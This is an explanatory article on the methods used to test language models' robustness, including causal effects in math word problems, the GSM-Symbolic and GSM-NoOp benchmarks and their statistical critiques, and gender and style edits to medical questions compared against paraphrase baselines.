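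The "human" part of the graph is an assumption. Stolfo and colleagues do not claim to know how people solve these problems. They propose an intuitive mechanism, inspired by evidence that language and mathematical reasoning are independent in people. In other kinds of reasoning, wording clearly affects people's answers. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) describes the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which participants choose the cards that would test a rule. People often wrongly picked the two cards that matched the terms of the rule, and the language models chose correctly more often. The graph makes more sense as a standard for correct reasoning than as a description of human reasoning, and none of the calculations depend on which it is.

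The framework assumes that the models did not see the problems in training, and the paper calls the possibility that they did a key limitation. As a check, the paper removes the question from each template, which makes the total and direct effects about equal, as they would be for random guesses. It concludes that memorised patterns in the templates did not affect the measurements. The check shows that the models weren't guessing the operation from the story alone. But a model that had memorised whole problems could also fail without the question, so the check can't rule out that kind of memorisation. New numbers prevent a model from repeating a stored answer, but it could still recognise a familiar text and recall that it calls for subtraction.

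### Retired models

The GPT-3 Davinci result is the hardest to check because OpenAI's interface returned only the most probable tokens, so the experimenters could not see the probabilities of all 300 numbers. The usual limit was 5 tokens, which OpenAI raised to 100 for the main experiments. The correct result was still missing from the list in fewer than 10% of cases. In those cases, Stolfo and colleagues calculated total effects by either using the probability of the last token on the list, which understates the change, or setting the change to zero. For direct effects, they left the pairs out. Leaving them out probably removed some of the largest drops in confidence, so GPT-3's direct effect on confidence may have been even higher than reported. The changed-answer scores depend only on the most probable number, so the limit should have affected them much less.

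Nobody can simply rerun the experiment, because OpenAI has retired the GPT-3 models it used. OpenAI announced the retirement on 6 July 2023, the same month that Stolfo and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for Davinci-002, Davinci-003 and Curie. The fourth version, an early instruction-tuned Davinci, fell under the same deadline for older models. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point after which a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface.

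OpenAI told developers to switch to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it had "trained similarly to text-davinci-003". Results from a similar model could not have confirmed or refuted the original figures, and the replacement was itself scheduled to shut down on 28 September 2026. The documentation for the published code, *Causal Analysis of Mathematical Reasoning in Neural Language Models*, also does not list Davinci-003 among the models on which the authors tested the code.

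Researchers can still download GPT-2, the EleutherAI models and the templates, so they can repeat the less surprising half of the study. They could also run the changed-answer test on a current model. The confidence measure would be harder to run because it needs token probabilities. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message users get when they request them: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The paper's scores are all for models from 2023 or earlier and are now of historical interest.

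### Later uses of the graph

The framework has stayed in use after newer models replaced the ones it was first used to test. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) applied it to natural language inference, using pairs such as "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar", which share a context and differ in one term. The right label depends on how the two terms are related (brown sugar is a kind of sugar) and on the direction of the context. After "I do not have any", a statement about sugar implies the same statement about brown sugar, but after "I have some", the implication runs the other way.

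The context corresponds to the template, and the pair of terms to the operands. To measure a direct effect, Rozanova and colleagues replaced "students" and "first-year students" with "people" and "women", which leaves the label unchanged. To measure a total effect, they replaced the terms with a pair that changes the label. The table shows how often the models' answers changed after these replacements, alongside the models' accuracy on SNLI. HELP is a small training set of examples about this kind of logic.

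| Model | Accuracy on SNLI | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.6% | 0.341 | 0.350 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 0.343 | 0.613 |
| RoBERTa-large with HELP | 73.8% | 0.276 | 0.754 |
| BART-large | 93.5% | 0.342 | 0.618 |
| BART-large with HELP | 72.7% | 0.268 | 0.766 |

The two models with the best causal scores had the worst accuracy on SNLI. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that discouraging shortcuts in training may lower benchmark scores, because the shortcuts work on the benchmarks. The models trained only on the large standard datasets were especially bad at changing their answers when a new context required it. One version of RoBERTa was 94.9% accurate on SNLI but among the least sensitive to context.

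The method has the same weaknesses here as in arithmetic. With only two labels, a model that got every pair backwards would have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1. Swapping contexts also replaces most of the sentence, and the odd wording that results might affect the model's prediction. In one example, "He has no interest in seafood" becomes "I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood".

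Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, tried to repair the problem that the operation cannot change alone. They distinguish a question's deep structure, its core meaning, from its surface structure, and point out that editing the deep structure always changes the surface too. To isolate the effect of meaning, one would need a question with the edited wording and the original meaning, and no such question exists. As a substitute, they make a second edit that resembles the first but leaves the meaning alone. Starting only from questions the model answered correctly, they calculate

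$$\text{ADCE} = P(\text{answer changes after the deep edit}) - P(\text{answer changes after the surface edit})$$

where ADCE stands for approximated direct causal effect. For "What is 50 times 20?", the deep edit blanks out the 50, and the surface edit blanks out the "is". The surface edit is a reference edit. For Mark's trees, the same approach could compare replacing "plants" with "cuts down" and replacing "plants" with "puts in", which gets closer to the effect of the operation than swapping whole templates does.

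The accuracy of the approximation depends on how well the two edits match. Blanking out a number makes the question unanswerable, so a model can score well just by detecting that something is missing. Subtracting one flip rate from another also assumes that the effects of wording and meaning are additive, and a flip rate counts any changed answer, even if the new answer is wrong.

Han and colleagues tested 12 models on five tasks that covered arithmetic, logic and common sense. Most had positive scores, meaning they changed their answers more often when the meaning changed than when only the surface did. The commercial GPT and Claude models relied mainly on meaning. The open models were more sensitive to the surface, though larger ones were less so. Llama-3-8B had a negative score on a task about whether one sentence entails another, so surface edits changed its answers more often than edits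 to the meaning did. Its score improved after training on examples of the task.

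## GSM-Symbolic: new numbers, added clauses and disputed conclusions

Stolfo and colleagues chose their edits to test particular arrows in a causal graph. The better-known *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in familiar school word problems without such a graph. It tested 25 models on the new versions and reported lower accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, drew a much broader conclusion than Stolfo and colleagues had. They hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They presented the paper in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

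The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school maths questions that need only the four basic operations. It is so widely used that some of its test questions may be in models' training data (contamination). Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the test questions into templates with gaps for names and numbers, and added conditions to ensure, for example, that the answer was a whole number. They generated 50 variants of each template, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions. Each prompt included eight worked examples before the question, and the models wrote out their steps.

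Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems harder by adding clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. Adding a second clause, which gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, reduces the price to $18. Another dataset, GSM-NoOp, is named after a computer instruction that does nothing, and adds a clause that should not affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of five models, in percent.

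| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The paper states that all models did worse with new names and numbers, but in its own results GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points and o1-mini, another 2024 OpenAI model, rose from 93.0% on the original questions to 94.5% on the variants. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

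### Chance variation between test sets

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it remarkable that a model's score varied across the 50 test sets, since each set requires the same reasoning. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that a model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes would show this much variation by chance. If it answers each question correctly with probability $p$, its number of correct answers out of 100 follows a binomial distribution with standard deviation

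$$\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.82$, this is 3.8 questions, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically be about 17 points apart.

The formula also accounts for the paper's finding that scores varied more on the harder problems. The standard deviation rises from 2.2 percentage points at 95% accuracy to 5 at 50%, whatever makes the problems hard. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead took the greater variation as a sign that matching patterns had become harder for the models.

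The actual scores varied slightly less than the formula predicts. The standard deviation was 3.4 points for Phi-3.5-mini, and 3.0 for Gemma2-9b, where the formula gives 4.1. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to the templates. Let $p_t$ be the model's chance of solving a random variant of template $t$, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these chances. Every test set contains one variant of each template, so the variance of the number correct is

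$$\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) = 100\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2$$

The binomial variance is therefore an upper limit. A model that always solved half the templates and never the other half would get exactly 50 questions right in every set.

To test whether the models did worse on the variants than on the original questions, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 scores with the score on the originals, which they treated as exact. Phi-3.5-mini scored 5.9 points higher on the originals than its average over the 50 sets. That average has a standard error of $3.38/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.48$ points, so the gap is about 12 standard errors. However, the original questions are also one choice of names and numbers, and the score on any single set typically differs from the average by about 3.4 points. If the originals count as a 51st set, the gap is only 1.7 standard deviations, and chance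 would produce one at least that large about one time in twelve.

Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for chance in both scores and found a significant difference for only 4 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better. Two of these four results probably come from copying errors in the original paper. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same average score on the variants (25.6%) and the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have the same average, 74.6%. Other researchers reran the base versions on the variants in 2026 and got 47.7% for Gemma-7b and 47.4% for Llama3-8b.

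The evidence for a general decline is weak. In paired tests across seven model families, Ivanova and colleagues found a difference with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest model in each family and 0.078 for the smallest. All the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if the original numbers happened to be easy, every model would have benefited. A drop across many models is therefore weaker evidence than a drop across the same number of independent experiments.

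### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the variants may simply involve harder arithmetic. GSM-Symbolic prints only one template in full, based on a question about a child's toys. In the original question, there are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, and the total is 62, so there are 14 balls. In the template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot generate the original question. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they checked that the original values met all the conditions, but for this template the check evidently did not cover the ranges.

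To estimate how much this matters, Ivanova and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini simple additions and fitted a formula that predicts its accuracy from the number of digits and the number of carries. They then applied the formula to the three calculations in the toy problem, treating the subtraction as an addition. With numbers from the template's ranges, the predicted chance of getting all three right is

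$$0.949 \times 0.941 \times 0.920 \approx 0.821$$

With smaller ranges that include the original values, it is

$$0.955 \times 0.954 \times 0.950 \approx 0.866$$

A model that always chose the right operations would therefore lose 4.5 points to arithmetic errors alone, close to the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini actually lost. (Phi-3.5-mini's actual score on the variants also happens to be 82.1%.) For Llama3-8b-instruct, the predicted loss is only 0.8 points.

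The calculation shows that larger numbers could explain much of the decline, but it covers only one template and is based on standalone additions, not additions within word problems. It may also overstate how often Phi-3.5-mini makes arithmetic mistakes in its written solutions. The formula gives an accuracy of at most 86.6% for questions with three small calculations, but the model solved 88% of the original questions, even though it could also fail by misreading them.

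Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence that arithmetic matters less for other models. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct for GSM8K and 98.3% for the variants. At those rates, the chance of an arithmetic error in a three-equation problem would rise by less than 2 points, compared with a reported drop in accuracy of 7.9 points.

Their evidence is stronger for the problems with two relevant clauses added. Gemma2-9b-it still got 97.1% of its equations right on these problems, but its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. Even if the number of equations doubled from three to six, arithmetic errors would explain only about 11 of these 37 points. But the added clauses make the problems harder for anyone, so this drop does not show that a model fails to reason on problems it could solve before.

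### Fifty questions from one template

The 5,000 variants carry less information than 5,000 unrelated questions would. A model that misreads the phone-call problem once will probably misread it with other prices too, so its answers to variants of one template are not independent. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the variance in right and wrong answers comes from differences between templates. For estimating accuracy on school problems in general, the 5,000 answers are then worth

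$$\frac{5000}{1 + 49\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, that is about 196.

Differences in difficulty between templates largely cancel out when variants are compared with originals, but only if the analysis matches each original with the variants from its own template.

The researchers who ran the models again in 2026 did this with a mixed model, a regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty. They tested 20 of the open models, none larger than 27 billion parameters. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct, and let $V$ be 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. For template $t$,

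$$\log \frac{P(Y = 1)}{P(Y = 0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The random effect $u_t$ is high for an easy template and low for a hard one. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_1}$ is the odds of solving a variant divided by the odds of solving the original of the same template. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 0.33. If the model has a 90% chance of solving an original, its odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.33 gives odds of about 3 to 1 for a variant, or a 75% chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.11 to 0.79, which in this example corresponds to a 50% to 88% chance of solving a variant.

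Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop in accuracy before a correction for testing many models, but only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant after it.

These results don't show that the other models were robust. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not statistically significant. Each template has only one original question, so the comparison is imprecise however many variants the researchers generate. Testing many more original questions would help, as would writing new questions that resemble the originals but have never appeared online.

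The new scores also differed from the published ones, by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 on the variants. Some of these differences may come from model updates, since the original paper did not identify the exact version of each model, and others are suspected copying errors. The drops from the original questions to the variants did not differ systematically between the two studies.

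### Number size is a mediator

The 2026 researchers extracted every integer from the questions and confirmed that templates other than the toy one also produced larger numbers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, meaning that at some cutoff the share of integers below it differed by 12 percentage points between originals and variants. Their test gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats the integers as independent, and integers from the same template are not. Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, though they acknowledged that more answers had three digits.

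The researchers then added a measure of number size, $M$, to the regression:

$$\log \frac{P(Y = 1)}{P(Y = 0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 M + u_t$$

The table covers the eight models with a significant drop and shows the odds ratio for variants before and after this adjustment. The p-values are not corrected for testing several models.

| Model | Odds ratio before | p-value before | Odds ratio after | p-value after |
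|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | < 0.001 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma2-9b | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

The shift in numbers is a mediator in the causal graph, although the researchers call it a confound. Turning an original into a variant changes the numbers, and larger numbers cause more errors, so the path is $V \rightarrow M \rightarrow Y$. Number size is not a common cause of $V$ and $Y$, because it does not determine whether a question is an original or a variant. The first odds ratio in each row therefore estimates the total effect of using a variant, and the second estimates the direct effect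 that does not pass through number size.

Whether the total or the direct effect is relevant depends on the claim. Predicting how well a model would do on these new questions requires the total effect, because arithmetic errors also produce wrong answers. The direct effect is closer to what matters for the claim that models memorised the originals or can't work out which operations to use.

The adjustment makes the drop non-significant for four of the eight models, but that doesn't show that their direct effect is zero. Gemma-2b and Mathstral have the same adjusted odds ratio, 0.49, but only Mathstral's is significant. When the researchers used a simpler method to calculate significance, only Gemma-2b's was. Gemma-2b's odds ratio barely changed with the adjustment, from 0.42 to 0.49, so it would be wrong to attribute its drop to larger numbers. Phi-3.5-mini's changed much more, from 0.33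 to 0.59, which fits the earlier estimate from additions.

A significant remainder is also hard to interpret, because $M$ measures only the integers in the question, not fractions, decimals or the difficulty of each calculation. For Phi-2, arithmetic may account for more of the drop than the adjustment detected. Its adjusted odds ratio of 0.31 seems to suggest that most of the drop has nothing to do with arithmetic, but the drop disappeared when the researchers had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. Its accuracy was then 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants.

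The request for a program is itself a compound edit, because it changes the format of the worked examples and the answer and also moves the arithmetic from the model to the program. Phi-2 also left many questions unanswered with the original prompt, but not with the other prompts. Gemma2-9b's drop was no longer significant when the researchers only reworded the worked examples, even though the model still did its own arithmetic.

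### The clause about the small kiwis

The largest drops in accuracy came on GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the variants without an added clause to 63.1% on those with one. The paper's headline drop of up to 65% comes from Phi-3-mini, which fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set to 18.0% with the added clause, a loss of 65.7 percentage points. Measured against the variants without the clause, which are the better baseline, it lost 62.7 points. Ivanova and colleagues doubted the effect of new numbers but confirmed that the drop on GSM-NoOp was statistically significant for all 25 models.

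Worked examples did not reliably help. When Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved variants of the same problem without the added clause, accuracy stayed about the same, though a few weaker models improved considerably. Examples from other GSM-NoOp problems, whose solutions ignored the added clause, didn't help Llama-3-8B or Phi-3.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) had already found a similar weakness in a more tightly controlled test, which added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. The sentences came from templates that varied the topic, the size of the number and whether the character's name resembled one in the problem. The resulting 58,052 examples let researchers compare the effects of these features.

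Adding a clause is also a compound edit, because it makes the problem longer, introduces another number and may suggest that the number matters. GSM-NoOp had no reference edit to separate these changes, but *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) supplies one. The study used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to write new NoOp clauses and filler clauses of the same length that contained the same number. The filler lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when models answered directly and 5.2 points when they reasoned step by step, while the NoOp clauses lowered it by roughly 10 points in both cases. Filler without digits had no detectable effect.

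Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the drop. Between half and two thirds of the drop also occurs with filler that contains a number. If the effects add, roughly 3 to 5 points remain for the misleading meaning of the NoOp clause, though the filler may also have suggested a calculation in some problems.

### Auditing the clauses

A NoOp clause tests robustness only if it is irrelevant. One published example asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins, if the buyers plan to give away three loaves and two muffins. The paper's answer, $60, ignores the donation. Two OpenAI models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. Donating bread does not change what it cost, but the question presents the donation as a condition, and a reader might reasonably suppose the condition has a purpose.

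In a clearer example, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the task is to find what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview calculated last year's total, $261.90.

Apple released the GSM-Symbolic templates and questions but not GSM-NoOp, so nobody outside the original team can check how many clauses are like the first example and how many are like the second. Keeping test data private can prevent contamination, but it also prevents other researchers from finding faulty items. Apple could have given the data to an independent auditor instead of publishing it.

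In 2026, Benjamin Sturgeon, who works on AI alignment, reported a replication with new clauses and shared the audited data on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions in the style of the published examples, and 945 of the clauses were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified these as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and put only 117 (12.4%) in the first group.

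Sturgeon tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the audit, the new clauses caused a drop similar to the original one. On the 117 clauses that were truly irrelevant, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. He concluded that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra information was there for a reason.

The audit correctly removed some clauses, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points, not three, which changes the score. But it also removed one that mentioned a lower price last month. That clause is like the one about last year's prices in Liam's problem, because a careful reader would use the current price in both.

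The margin of error is about 4 points either way for 117 questions at about 95% accuracy, and slightly more if several questions come from the same template. This rules out a 32-point drop for GPT-4o on clauses of this kind, but not a drop of a few points. Claude Opus, which also judged the clauses, kept 36% of them, and accuracy showed no detectable drop on that larger set either. The two auditors often disagreed about individual clauses, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

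A more serious problem is that the filter may have selected easy items. Suppose that all 945 clauses were irrelevant, but that 30% of them led language models to make an unnecessary calculation. If GPT-5.5 also tended to use the numbers in those clauses and therefore labelled them ambiguous, the models' accuracy would drop by 30 points before filtering and not at all after it. Sturgeon's results would look the same, even though every error was a real failure to ignore irrelevant information. Using a different company's model as the auditor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies are trained on similar text.

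Testing people on the problems that the audit removed could settle the question. If most of them also subtracted the small kiwis or used last month's price, the clauses would be ambiguous. If they ignored the clauses and the models did not, the original criticism would still apply to those models. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Sturgeon tested people.

### From accuracy to reasoning

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the declines would not be statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a solver with true understanding should solve every renamed version of a problem if it solves the original, and none if it fails the original, rather than have a 90% chance of solving each. Gemma2-9b's answers did not follow this pattern when only the names changed.

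This argument holds even if average accuracy doesn't drop. A model that solves a problem about Sophie but fails the same problem about Liam is not robust in the ordinary sense, because its answer depends on something that should not matter.

But this is weak evidence that the model lacks genuine reasoning. A person who understands a problem can still copy a number wrongly. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and say they believe such slips are very rare in people who do simple sums on paper, but they did not measure how rare. It is also odd to expect someone who failed the original question through carelessness to fail every other version. The answers show that the model's procedure is unreliable, but the model may still be working out which operations a problem needs.

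Contamination would not establish the conclusion either. If a model had memorised some of the original answers, its score on the originals would overstate its ability, and its score on the variants, which was 94.9% for GPT-4o, would be the better measure.

The original experiments support the narrower claims that many small models from 2024 were less reliable on school math problems than their GSM8K scores suggested, and that all 25 models often used numbers they should have ignored. It is unknown how many of those numbers a careful person would also have used.

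Later models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did almost as well on problems with an added clause that passed the audit as on problems without one. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded maths problems and found larger drops in accuracy for smaller models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable.

Some open models still look fragile when a program changes the numbers in word problems. In an automated test of DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma 4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B), accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points on GSM8K problems but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two other collections. The test counts only problems the model had solved with the original numbers, so the baseline is 100%. Any model that makes occasional random mistakes would therefore score lower with new numbers, even if they were no harder.

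## Gender and race swaps compared with ordinary paraphrases

Random mistakes also complicate tests for bias, because a model that makes them will change some of its answers after any edit, including one that changes a patient's gender. Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and left out those where gender was clinically relevant. They then swapped every gendered term, changing "he" to "she", for example. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap, and to 14.1% after a paraphrase of one sentence that left gender unchanged.

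The gender swap changed about 137 answers, but we can't conclude from that count alone that the model is sensitive to gender. An answer can flip because of the new gender, the model's general sensitivity to wording, or chance. Only the last two causes apply to the paraphrase, the reference edit, which flipped about 130 answers. Gender could still have caused more than seven flips, because the two edits may have flipped different questions for different reasons, and flip rates don't simply add.

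The comparison also does not rule out a modest gender effect. The one-sided p-value for the difference of 0.8 percentage points is 0.27, which implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from about −2 to 3 points. With a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the gender swap flipped 7.4% of the answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.038). The larger model's answers thus seem to be slightly more sensitive to gender than to rewording, and the smaller model's result is compatible with an effect of the same size.

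### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it changes the text about as much as the targeted edit does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens paraphrased in medical questions from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of a small Llama model rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore hide a real effect, and a heavy rewrite could appear to show an effect of gender only because it changed more words than the paraphrase it was compared with.

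They measured the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed and told GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to write a paraphrase that changed the same share. It had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of that target. If it failed, they used the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target. In one question, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms hurt when she sneezes. The only sign of her gender is the "F" in "28F", which is one token out of 58. The matched paraphrase changes her "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

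A second, simpler baseline added an irrelevant sentence to the start of the question: "A family member came with me to the appointment."

Token matching worked for 98% of the gender edits but much less well for edits that rewrote the patient's style, half of which changed more than half the tokens. When a targeted edit changed over 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases matched it closely enough, and the rest changed too few tokens.

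The share of tokens changed is also a crude measure of how much an edit changes a medical question. "Fairly intense" is arguably worse than "somewhat intense", and a doctor might reasonably act on the difference, so the paraphrase may alter the clinical content more than the gender swap does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can alter meaning, which would make the baseline too high and the test too strict.

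### Effects that flip no answers

Suppose a model is asked whether a patient needs treatment, and it gives "yes" a probability of 90% when the patient is male and 60% when the patient is female. The most probable answer is "yes" both times, so the flip rate is zero, even though the probability of "no" rises from 10% to 40%.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures this kind of change. Let $P$ be the probabilities of the possible answers before the edit and $Q$ the probabilities after it, and let $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$ be their average. Then

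$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_k P(k) \log_2 \frac{P(k)}{M(k)}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit and depends on the order of the two distributions. JSD is the same in either order and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

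| Probability of "yes" before and after | Answer flips | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, then 0.60 | No | 0.091 |
| 0.55, then 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 |

The change that flips the answer is by far the smaller of the two.

For each question $i$, Yang and colleagues compared the original $p_i$ with the targeted edit $p_i'$ and with the paraphrase $p_i''$, and took the difference:

$$D_i = \text{JSD}(p_i, p_i') - \text{JSD}(p_i, p_i'')$$

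A paired t-test then checks whether the average $D_i$ is greater than zero. Pairing removes differences between questions, because a borderline question that is highly sensitive to any edit contributes to both terms of $D_i$.

The flip rate is one value for the whole dataset, while JSD gives a value for each item. The flip rate loses information before any averaging, when it reduces each set of probabilities to a single answer. Averaging doesn't explain its weakness, as Yang and colleagues point out, because the test averages the JSD values too. In their simulations, tests based on JSD and KL reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate detected hardly more often than chance. However, JSD requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

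### What MedPerturb claimed

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on edited medical cases. For 100 of their 200 original cases, a small Llama model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain ("maybe", "I think") or made the language colourful ("wow", "really", "very"). Four language models and 36 medical students then decided whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive further resources such as a lab test.

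They concluded that edits to gender and style influenced the models more than the students. (The reverse held for format. When GPT-4 had turned cases into summaries, the students recommended home care over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations barely changed.) Their evidence on gender and style is the mutual information between answers to the original case and answers to the edited one:

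$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a, b} P(a, b) \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a, b)$ is the share of cases with answer $a$ before the edit and $b$ after it. Gourabathina and colleagues took higher values to mean more stable decisions. The students scored higher on nearly every comparison.

However, mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. In Yang and colleagues' rerun, a small Llama model recommended further resources in 99% of the original cases. Even if such a model never changed an answer, its mutual information would be only 0.056. A model that said "yes" half the time and changed 20% of its answers would score 0.193. Gourabathina and colleagues turned to this measure because the models gave nearly the same answer to every case on two of the three questions, but the measure makes a stable model look unstable when its answers vary so little.

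However, no student saw two versions of the same case, so disagreements between students would have made them look less stable. The students still scored higher.

The original claim compares models with people, so a paraphrase baseline can't refute it. A model that reacts to any rewording would still react more to a gender swap than a person whose answers stay steady. The baseline can, however, test the explanation Gourabathina and colleagues suggest, that the models may rely on cues about gender and style. Testing the comparison itself would require showing the paraphrases to students too.

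### Five of 120 tests

Yang and colleagues applied their method to the four edits, the three questions and two Llama models, using five measures: flip rate, mutual information, a correlation coefficient, JSD and KL. Of the 120 tests against the matched paraphrase, 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved the colourful edit and the 8-billion-parameter model, on the questions about home care and clinic visits. For home care, the edit's flip rate was 17 percentage points higher than the paraphrase's.

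Even this result may not show a reaction to style, because words such as "really" and "very" can make a symptom sound worse, and changing the advice would then be sensible. The paraphrases for the colourful edit also tended to change too few tokens, which would exaggerate the edit's effect, although the shortfall was usually small.

Neither swapping nor removing the patient's gender had a significant effect on either model compared with the paraphrase or the irrelevant sentence. With only 100 cases, though, a small effect could easily go undetected.

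A weaker test compares each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and found that 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model differed by more than sampling noise. These included the gender swap with the larger model on two of the three questions. Only 2 of the 14 were also significant against the paraphrase. The gender swap changed the larger model's answers, but not detectably more than the paraphrase did. Coupled sampling, which gives both prompts the same random draws, would reduce the sampling noise but not the models' sensitivity to wording.

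Part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from differences between the two tests. The comparison with repeated runs used the ten sampled answers. The comparison with paraphrases used token probabilities for JSD and KL, and a majority vote over three sampled answers for the other three measures. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate these differences from the change of baseline.

They also ran a positive control to check that their method could detect an effect, swapping the patient's gender and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far above the baseline. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. Nine of the ten results for the two models were not significant, and the tenth was borderline (p = 0.046).

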